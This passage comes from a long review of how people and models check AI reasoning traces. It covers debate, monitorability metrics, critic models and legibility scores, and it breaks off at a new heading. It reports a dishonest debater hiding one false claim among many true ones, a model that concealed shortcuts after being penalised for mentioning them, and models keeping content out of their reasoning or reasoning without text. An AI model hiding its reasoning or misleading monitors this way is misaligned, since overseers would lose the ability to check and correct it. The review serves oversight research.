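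Probes could still make influence practical to measure. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes can predict the importance scores that resampling produces, using a tiny fraction of the computation. A tool could use these predictions to suggest which sentences an overseer should read first. The tool would need the model's activations, and companies that withhold even the raw trace are unlikely to give users access to them.

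### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Activations can also show when an answer becomes likely inside the model. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared that point with the point at which the answer appears in the text. They tested nine open models on seven sets of problems in mathematics, logic, planning and science.

At the end of each step, the researchers used the logit lens to convert the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. If the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to it. A step counted as aligned if the model was committed and the answer had already appeared in the text, or if neither was true.

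For example, suppose a trace has ten steps, the model becomes committed at step 3, and the answer first appears at step 9. Only steps 1, 2, 9 and 10 are aligned, so alignment is 40%.

The average across all models and problem sets was 61.9%. Results varied much more between problem sets than between models. One model scored 91.4% on a set of explicit logic problems, while another scored only 4.4% on a set that requires planning a route through a network of facts.

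Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of the mismatches they detected as "confabulated", meaning that the internal signal barely changed while the text continued. Much of this text seems to have been unnecessary, because replacing it with unrelated text hardly changed the accuracy of the final answers.

The 61.9% figure concerns timing. It doesn't mean that 38.1% of steps are false or that the model ignored them. A person who guesses an answer early and then writes out a valid proof would also score badly, because the written answer comes at the end. The measure also relies on simple text matching, so a number repeated from the question, for example, could count as the conclusion.

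### Stored state or explanation?

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that people misunderstand what reasoning text is for. They ask the reader to imagine a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The words have to help the person continue after each memory loss, but they needn't record every calculation or mean what an observer would expect.

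A language model works under a similar constraint. It produces each token from the text so far, and anything else it carries over to the next token could be recomputed from that text. Levy and colleagues therefore describe the tokens as state, the stored information that a computation needs to continue.

They illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from all the earlier ones:

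42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

The program needs the first five numbers to produce 42, but someone who saw only those numbers wouldn't learn the rule. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its record would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and every entry would look wrong even though the program worked correctly.

The argument explains how a trace can be both necessary and misleading, but it doesn't show that models use private codes. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on huge amounts of ordinary language may make models more likely to store information in words with their usual meanings, and they leave open how strong this tendency is.

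The main reply is that written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. A model can do only so much computation before producing each token, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results. Macar and colleagues, citing Emmons, Jenner and others (2025), use this argument to suggest that important goals and conclusions will often appear in the text when a decision is complex. Du and colleagues found more traces with consequential steps on harder problems, which is consistent with this argument.

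Li and colleagues' results fit the reply less well. Across 35 combinations of model and problem set, alignment was lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42). But the planning problems account for much of this pattern, and a rank correlation was weaker and could be due to chance. Timing is also a poor test of the reply, because a model may need its early steps to reach an answer and then keep writing long after reaching it.

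The reply gives better evidence that the writing influences the model's answer than that the writing means what it appears to mean. If a model can't solve a problem without writing, the writing must matter, but the program that adds 10 to every number also needs what it writes, even though a reader would misread those numbers. The reply therefore also depends on models' tendency to use words in their ordinary sense, which could weaken if developers trained models on how their traces look.

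On this view, an overseer has more reason to rely on a trace when the model fails without it. Most of the experiments on how well people check reasoning used school arithmetic, where the written steps tend to matter least to the model's answer. Those experiments can show how well people find errors, but they provide little evidence of how well people would understand a model that depends on its trace.

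## Which errors escape when every step looks sound?

A reader can check every step of an argument and still accept a conclusion that doesn't follow. Suppose a model has to say whether Janet's ducks make a profit, and it answers:

1. The ducks lay 16 eggs a day.
2. Janet eats three and bakes with four, which leaves nine.
3. She sells the nine for 2 dollars each and takes in 18 dollars.
4. The ducks therefore make a profit.

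The first three lines are correct. The fourth may also be true, but that depends on the cost of feeding the ducks, which the model left out. A reader who compares each line with the problem will find no conflict.

Errors can sit in three places, and each place calls for a different kind of reading.

| Where the error is | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a unit | "13 − 4 = 8" | Check that line |
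| Between units | One line gives Janet nine eggs a day to sell, and a later line has a neighbour buying a dozen of them every day | Compare the two lines |
| Outside the units | A verdict on profit that ignores the cost of feed | Notice that something is missing |

Whether an error belongs in the first or second row depends on how a designer divides the text into steps. If the designer puts the nine eggs and the dozen eggs in the same step, a conflict between steps becomes an error within one step. Regrouping doesn't help with the third row, because the cost of feed isn't in the text.

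### Planted errors in moral judgments

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared how often people notice these kinds of error. They recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw one example: an image, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

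The researchers started with 400 situations from a benchmark that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote reasoning for the benchmark's verdict and for the opposite one. After another model and two human annotators had checked that this reasoning was sound, the researchers left some of it alone and planted one error in the rest:

- For an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
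- For a contradiction, they reversed a claim so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The table shows how many said yes.

| Reasoning | All participants | Verdict matched the benchmark | Verdict contradicted the benchmark |
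|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People missed about three in five omissions. Balanced accuracy was about 62% for omissions, 77% for contradictions and 75% for hallucinations. The figure for omissions may be too high, because participants didn't have to say what the error was. If they would have flagged 15.5% of the examples with omissions for some unrelated reason, they noticed the omission itself in only about 28%.

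Some of the omissions may not have needed flagging, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found some of the deleted steps too obvious to mention. If a model writes that a man is taking a stranger's bag and concludes that he is acting wrongly, most readers will supply the premise that theft is wrong without noticing that it was missing. Readers lose nothing in such cases, but the same habit leads them to accept arguments whose missing premise is false.

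### Agreement and tone

People were much more likely to report an error when the verdict was wrong by the benchmark's standard (last two columns of the table). They flagged both flawed and sound reasoning more often, so their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed (balanced accuracy moved by at most three points for any type of error). Some of the extra flags on sound reasoning were reasonable, though, because someone who rejects a moral verdict may fairly suspect the argument for it.

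Participants also rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.82), and people who gave higher ratings were less likely to have flagged an error. Those who missed a planted error averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the averages of 4.21 and 3.23 among people who read sound reasoning. Those who flagged one averaged 3.30 and 1.99.

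These links are correlations. Everyone answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have lowered people's agreement. Alternatively, people may have checked reasoning less carefully when they already agreed with its verdict. Park and colleagues say they haven't shown that agreement reduces attention.

The researchers varied the tone at random by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of examples with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral one and 40.5% with a confident one, while their agreement and trust stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize reasoning less, especially for omissions. However, these percentages seem to include examples with sound reasoning, because they average 46%, whereas participants reported errors in 58% of the flawed examples. Part of the drop may therefore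 come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

### Omissions in ordinary model output

Studies that plant errors can show which ones people miss, but not how often models make such errors on their own. Park and colleagues had six models explain their verdicts on 200 situations and used GPT-5.2 to classify the errors. Omissions were the most common type, at roughly 56% to 68%. If that ranking is right, models most often make the type of error that people are least likely to catch.

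The ranking is more reliable than the totals. The paper presents the 56% to 68% as a share of all explanations, but these figures may be shares of the errors instead, because in a follow-up test the judge found errors of any type in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own explanations. With the same instructions, the judge also reported errors in 20% of the reasoning that people had verified as sound, so many of the errors in that 23% could be false alarms. However, two annotators who reviewed a sample of the classifications agreed on 92% of them.

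### Looking for the link between two lines

Mathematicians face unstated premises whenever they read a proof, because no proof spells out every justification. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged whether six short proofs were valid.

One of the proofs concerns whole numbers whose square is divisible by 3, and it tries to show that the number itself must be divisible by 3. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

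1. Let *n*² = 3*x*, where *x* is a whole number.
2. Then 3 divides *n*².
3. Since *n*² = 3*x*, *n* × *n* = 3*x*.
4. Thus 3 divides *n*.

Every line is true, and so is the theorem, but the proof leaves out a fact it depends on. It works for 3 only because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied. If each 3 becomes a 4, the same four lines "prove" that a number must be divisible by 4 if its square is. This is false, because 2 is not divisible by 4 but its square is.

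Five of the mathematicians accepted the proof and seven rejected it. Those who accepted it may have filled in the fact about primes, and those who rejected it may have thought the proof needed to state it. The mathematicians also split seven to five and six to six on two other proofs. Inglis and Alcock suggest that some of them may have missed problems that others saw, or that mathematicians disagree about how much a proof can leave unsaid. An overseer deciding whether an omission counts as an error will face the same difficulty.

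All 12 mathematicians rejected the three proofs that contained clear mistakes. The undergraduates accepted these proofs 28 times out of 54, about as often as they would have by guessing. They didn't read significantly faster than the mathematicians, but they spent more of their reading time on formulas (55%, compared with 45%) and less on the words that connect one formula to the next. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines 78.8 times per proof, compared with 53.3 times for the undergraduates. Most of the extra movements went back and forth between neighbouring lines.

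To find out whether these movements were searches for a missing justification, Inglis and Alcock examined the longest proof. They sorted its transitions from one line to the next into those that needed a justification and those that didn't, such as a move to a new definition. They counted how often each reader went from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 times more at transitions that needed a justification than at those that didn't, and undergraduates 5.0 times more.

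These counts appear to be totals, and six of the eight transitions needed a justification. Someone who looked back equally often at every transition would therefore have a higher count for those that needed one. The study gives good evidence that experts look back more, but weaker evidence that they look back in the right places. Eye movements also can't show what a reader was thinking. The mathematicians knew far more mathematics, which may explain their verdicts better than their reading habits do.

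Still, the pattern suggests that experts check whether one line follows from another. An interface that shows one step at a time could make this harder if it hides the previous step.

### When nobody can find the false part

Looking back one line helps little when an argument has thousands of parts. Such arguments arise in debate, a proposed method for overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They break a disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one to dispute, and continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge reads only one path through the argument, because the whole argument may be impossible to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation short enough for a model to check can become far too long when it is broken into steps simple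 enough for a person.

The method assumes that an honest debater can find the false part of a dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe how this can fail, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a claim F that both debaters know to be false. The debater picks another statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

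- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose an argument consists of two assertions, "A" and "if A, then B," and B is false. In formal logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The second assertion is therefore false if A is true, and otherwise only the first is. When neither debater knows whether A is true, the honest one can say that the argument fails but not which assertion is false.

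The dishonest debater can split each assertion again, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false. A judge who checks ten at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. An honest argument with 1,024 correct steps would look the same to that judge. Rejecting every argument of this kind would keep out the dishonest ones, but also true conclusions that only a long argument can support.

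Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates between people about physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they were studying. The debater would choose smaller claims that were relevant, sounded like something an honest person would say, and had about an even chance of being true if the overall answer was wrong. But the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it isn't clear how often a well-prepared opponent would fail to find them.

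An overseer can meet a milder version of this problem outside debate. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a proposed software change that puts all the logic for a task into one enormous function. A reviewer may be confident that the function contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer who wrote it may not know where they are either.

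### Rewarding honest uncertainty

The reviewer in that example has useful knowledge that ordinary debate doesn't use. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that let a debater win by stating how likely each part is to be true, without finding the false one. This debater, the estimator, only assigns probabilities, while another model, the prover, argues for its own answer.

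1. The estimator says how likely the current claim is to be true.
2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover gains points if the new probabilities imply that the old estimate was wrong in the predicted direction, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
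5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

If the prover says that the last estimate was too low, the score for that round is:

prover's points = truth − estimate

Here truth is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. If the prover says the estimate was too high, the sign flips.

Suppose a dishonest prover breaks a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and reports that they can't all be true. The prover picks one and challenges the 90% as too low. It gains 0.1 points if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and challenging the 90% as too high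 would do no better. The prover could gain on average only if it could locate the false claim better than the estimator can.

An honest prover can gain points overall because an estimator that gives a true claim a low probability must eventually contradict itself or the human judge. Later rounds are worth more points, so exposing the contradiction in a later round makes up for earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold a dishonest prover's average gains close to zero without much more computation than the prover uses. For true answers to win, however, the prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable. Stability limits how much small errors in the parts can affect the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

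chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

A lower ρ (rho) means a sturdier argument. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. Removing this majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of ten steps that must all be right, the conclusion could always fail even if each step had only a 10% chance of error, because exactly one step could be wrong each time. Such a chain has a ρ of 10, and one with 100 steps has a ρ of 100.

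The reward that the proof guarantees to an honest prover shrinks quickly as ρ grows. With three levels of smaller claims, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 of a point when ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The proof's upper limit on the estimator's work also rises more than eightfold with each additional part at each level, so in practice the prover would have to split each claim into far fewer than ten parts.

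In her reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the method, Barnes praised the proof but said it didn't solve her original examples. She pointed out that their definition of stability at the time ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. That definition also caused an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 version of the paper corrects. The new definition allows long chains, but the method then saves little or no effort over checking everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to proof-checking software and using their method for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

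The work is entirely theoretical, with no tests of the rules on people or trained models. The method also relies on the person's judgment in the last round. Irving accepts that systematic human errors could undermine it, and Park and colleagues' results suggest one such error. If judges regularly overlook what a claim leaves out, a prover could learn to steer the debate towards incomplete claims.

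### Which remedies have people tried?

The most direct remedy for omissions is to ask the reader what is missing. Park and colleagues tested this on language models but not on people. They gave a model three instructions for checking the same reasoning.

| Instruction | Omissions caught | Sound reasoning flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% |
| Look for omissions, contradictions and hallucinations, with a definition of each | 79% | 20% |
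| Also check for a missing premise that the verdict needs | 90% | 50% |

Defining the types of error helped a great deal without adding false alarms. When pressed to look for gaps, the model caught a few more omissions but also reported gaps in half of the sound reasoning. If one chain in five had an omission and the rest were sound, about half of the model's flags would be right when it was given the definitions, but only 31% when it was pressed to look for gaps. People may react the same way, because every argument leaves something out and a reader who must find a gap can always name one.

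Another remedy is to write out the premises. Inglis and Alcock propose stating more of the links in a proof, so that readers can judge them without first having to work out what they are. They haven't tested this, and they warn that too much detail could distract stronger readers or leave them with nothing to think about. Schröppel's experiment with self-contained steps comes closest to testing the idea on model reasoning, and it found no clear effect on accuracy. Argument maps can also give an unstated premise its own box, but no experiment has measured whether readers then notice when the premise is false.

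Telling people to be careful seems to do little. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked readers either to check proofs or to understand them, and found negligible differences in how they read. Training has had more effect. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) taught students to explain each line of a proof to themselves as they read. The students paid more attention to logical relationships and understood the proof better, but that doesn't guarantee that they would catch more errors.

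Barnes and Christiano tried a remedy for arguments in which every claim is correct but the claims together mislead. They added a question to each round of debate, asking which answer the claims favour when taken together, so that the honest debater could dispute the overall inference instead of having to attack a true claim. They added this question after seeing the problem in debates between people, but they don't report how much it improved the judges' decisions.

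Researchers could use Park and colleagues' examples for a proper test, giving some readers the original question about errors and asking others to name a premise that the verdict needs but the reasoning doesn't state. Comparing the named premise with the deleted sentence would separate readers who found the gap from those who only suspected a problem. Much of the reasoning would have to be sound, because a question that helps readers find omissions could also make them reject good arguments.

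## What is left for people when machines check the steps?

A program can read a trace of several hundred sentences in seconds, so developers often have one model check another's reasoning and call in a person only when it finds a problem. *Technical primer* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitoring that detects concerning behaviour and then triggers automated safeguards or human review. OpenAI lists four automated layers that come before the human response in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

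The person's task changes as a result. Instead of searching a whole trace for an error, they decide whether a particular objection is right. Suppose the program has detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*, and the person upholds a share *u* of its correct flags and a share *v* of its false ones. Then:

- overall detection rate = *D* × *u*
- overall false-alarm rate = *F* × *v*

The table applies this to 1,000 traces, 50 of them flawed, with invented rates of 90% for *D*, 20% for *F*, 80% for *u* and 20% for *v*.

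| | Flawed traces | Sound traces |
|---|---|---|
| The program flags | 45 | 190 |
| The person upholds the flag | 36 | 38 |
| The program passes, so nobody reads | 5 | 760 |

The person reads 235 traces instead of 1,000, and their review raises the share of flags that are right from 19% to 49%. But they never see the five flawed traces that the program passed. Even if they also read 100 of the passed traces at random, they would have only about an even chance of seeing any of the five.

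### How much should a program check at once?

The size of the unit affects programs as well as people. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models check mathematics solutions one step at a time, with most of the solution hidden. Their method has four stages:

1. A model picks out each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to check it.
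2. The model checks the step's calculation on its own.
3. The model checks whether the step follows from its premises, without seeing the other steps.
4. A program follows the links between steps and marks any sound step that depends on a faulty one as an accumulation error.

The researchers compared this with showing the model everything up to the current step and asking it to classify the step directly. The table gives the share of steps that two models classified correctly in wrong solutions to GSM8K problems.

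| | Sound steps | Faulty steps | Steps that inherit an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The biggest gain is on inherited errors, which the program finds by following links, so the model no longer has to detect them. This works only if the model detects the original error. In Janet's problem, "16 × 3 = 48" is correct arithmetic and has no earlier steps to contradict, so the model will accept the whole solution unless it compares that line with the question.

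Hiding the other steps also produced more false alarms. On correct solutions to competition problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9% and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that planted errors were easier to detect than natural ones. When GPT-4o was shown all the earlier steps, it classified 75.3% of steps correctly in school arithmetic solutions with planted errors, but only 53.8% in solutions where another model had made its own errors. The reference labels also came from a model, and two of the researchers checked 71 of its annotations and found problems with five of the error labels. Most of the experiments on human readers used planted errors too. If people respond as GPT-4o did, those experiments overstate how many errors people would catch in ordinary use.

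Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Verification*, varied the size of the unit to suit the task. Their first task, which has a clear structure, starts with a row of four-digit numbers and adds neighbouring pairs to make the next row, until one number is left. Half of the solutions contained one wrong digit. The researchers scored each verifier with F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions it accepted and the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error.

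With two starting numbers there is only one addition, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored about 99 whether it checked the whole solution or each addition separately. With eight numbers there are 28 additions, and the model scored 49.5 on whole solutions and 98.1 when it saw one addition at a time. The instructions for checking whole solutions told it to examine every equation, and it seemed to do so in its written reasoning, but the result was still unreliable.

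Ordinary written solutions don't divide so neatly. For these, Fang and colleagues used *ProcessBench* and had the verifier check one paragraph at a time, given all the earlier paragraphs. The table shows results for olympiad-level problems.

| | Sound solutions accepted | First error found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole solution | 90.0% | 22.4% | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, by paragraph | 79.9% | 55.0% | 65.2 |
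| Llama 3.3 70B, whole solution | 90.0% | 30.9% | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, by paragraph | 64.6% | 57.0% | 60.5 |

Both models found many more errors when checking by paragraph, but they also rejected more sound solutions. Suppose a person reviews the flags on 1,000 such solutions, 100 of them flawed. With Qwen, checking by paragraph locates 33 more errors and adds 91 false alarms, about three for each extra error. With Llama, it locates 26 more errors and adds 229 false alarms, about nine for each. The F1 score improves for both models, but someone reviewing Llama's flags may find the extra work hard to justify.

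Checking by paragraph also takes more computation because the verifier makes a separate pass for each paragraph, which may account for some of the gain. On competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.7 when checking by paragraph and 66.5 with the premise method. *ProcessBench* already divides its solutions into paragraphs, so that difference may come from how much earlier text the verifier was given rather than the size of the unit. Fang and colleagues argue that picking out premises is unreliable in loosely written text, where leaving one out can make a sound step look unsupported.

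### What people do with a critic's objections

A critic is a model that explains what it thinks is wrong with a piece of work. Some of the best evidence on people who work with critics predates current models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic to review code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, though they still accepted some of its false reports. McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug can lead a reviewer into a mistake they would not have made unaided.

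Neither study asked people to check reasoning traces, where a critic's objections may be harder to judge. Only 30.6% of the flags from Chen and colleagues' tool for long traces were correct, so a reviewer might face many false ones. Chen and colleagues didn't record how many of the false flags their participants accepted.

A person can't correct an error that the critic accepts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models act as a jury on other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Three judged models produced 34 incorrect analyses, and the jury labelled only four of them as incorrect. It used the label "partially correct" more than twice as often as people did.

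One analysis claimed that hidden null characters (which mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language) would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim. Two people rejected it because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the program reserves enough memory. Each function on its own is consistent with the analysis, so a reader has to compare them to find the mistake.

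When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote evidence from the code for every condition of a flaw, the jury went to the other extreme and accepted almost no analysis as correct. A person reviewing what it flagged would have had to read nearly everything. The jury consisted of GPT-5.4, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, and GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better.

### Measuring whether a trace is readable

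Both the person and the program need a trace they can follow. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a legibility score from 0, for unintelligible text, to 4, for text that is easy to follow. The score measures whether someone who knows the language could follow the reasoning without outside help, not whether the reasoning is correct or faithful. A language model calibrated against human ratings assigns the score.

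Developers would report the average for each type of task. An average can hide a serious problem. If nine traces in ten score 4 and the tenth scores 0, the average is still 3.6. The proposal also covers only tasks that the model solves, while an overseer most needs a readable trace when the model has failed. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind already reports legibility in roughly this form, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish other evidence, so readers can't directly compare the three companies.

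Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, test whether a weaker reader can use the trace. They give a small model the first part of a larger model's trace and have it finish the problem, then repeat this with longer and longer parts. Their main score is the small model's average accuracy over all these lengths. If the small model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, then 40%, 60% and 80% after each further quarter, the average is 50%. If its accuracy on a different trace stays at 10% for the first three quarters and rises to 80% after the last, the average is about 28%, which suggests that the larger model skipped steps the small one needed.

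The researchers applied this to 84,396 traces by 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems. More accurate models tended to write traces that helped the small models less, but the link was weak (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th of 12 in how much its traces helped. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, the next most accurate after another GPT-OSS model, came first and third.

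Shorter traces weren't always more useful. Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest, averaging 686 tokens, and ranked seventh, while a model that averaged 5,716 tokens ranked second. The scores also gave some indication of how well weak models could verify a trace, though less so on questions that depend on facts than on mathematics and logic. All the readers were models, and a person might find 5,716 tokens exhausting even if a small model can use them. Finishing a solution is also a different skill from finding the error in one.

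### Measuring whether a trace is useful for monitoring

Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict a given property of a model's behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence (why the model gave an answer) from those about process (what steps it took).

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes such tests, in which a monitor reads the chain of thought and some background on the task, but not the final answer. In a test of influence, the question contains something that may sway the model, such as a hint, and the monitor has to detect any effect. In a test of process, the monitor names the theorems the model applied. Other tests concern the result, such as whether the model will indicate that information is missing or claim to have finished.

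*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues, scores monitors by multiplying two rates:

score = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Balanced accuracy averages the same two rates, so the measures can rank monitors differently.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags half at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
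| Never flags wrongly but misses half | 50% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Equally good at both | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A monitor that flags everything scores zero on the product, while monitors that do reasonably well on both counts score higher. Neither score shows how many flags would be false when problems are rare.

A monitor can also score well without help from the trace. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend comparing a monitor that sees both the reasoning and the actions with one that sees only the actions, and they call the difference in scores uplift. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a monitor correctly identified the cases where an authority's hint had changed a model's answer, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the uplift was zero.

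Li and colleagues use the experiments on hints and security flaws to argue that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. In the hint experiment, the monitor succeeded, but seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism inside the model failed, so nobody could tell whether the trace was faithful. In the security experiment, they removed a component of the model's internal state linked to its written identification of a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random components. The result suggests that what the model wrote was connected to what determined its answer, but the jury judged the analyses less accurately than it would have by always answering "correct".

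The security experiment gives weak evidence of faithfulness, because the difference from random components just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). But the argument doesn't depend on that evidence. Faithfulness concerns the relation between a trace and the model that wrote it, while monitorability also depends on the reader. A trace could faithfully record a subtle mistake that neither a jury nor a person can recognise.

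### More reasoning leaves no text to check

All these measures require the model to write down its reasoning. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

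One of AISI's tests measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Janet's problem is far easier than the problems at either limit. A current model that writes out its four steps probably doesn't need them, so an overseer can check the steps but has little reason to assume that the model relied on them.

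In the same tests, recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The results apply to explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes. Better language prediction from initial training and some changes to internal design improved models' ability to reason without text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text produced by other models could both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning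 as they become more capable. Since better language prediction is a basic aim of training, developers can't easily avoid making models better at reasoning without text.

Developers see similar changes in their own models. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the company's earlier models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still found its reasoning legible and informative. A company could therefore report a high legibility score while the trace contained less and less of the model's work.

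Extra training may recover some of what is lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The method needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples. It improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, such as training that compressed it. The reward measures a statistical link between the text and the output, so people would still need to test whether they can follow the resulting reasoning. The method also can't give an overseer a record of steps the model didn't need to write.

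### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also make a trace look better while making it less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported that it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts during one training run. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

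An overseer who counted the shortcuts mentioned in the traces would have concluded that the model was improving. Checking each step more carefully wouldn't have corrected that impression, because the relevant sentence was missing from the traces. The overseer would have had to compare the traces with what the model did. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this kind of accidental leakage into grading among several threats to monitorability, along with deliberately training a model against a monitor.

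The incident limits how developers can safely use a reader's flags. If a reader flags a bad step, the developer can fix the task, the tools or the scoring. If the developer instead trains the model to stop writing such steps, later readers may find fewer of them even if the behaviour has not changed.

### When a computer checks every step

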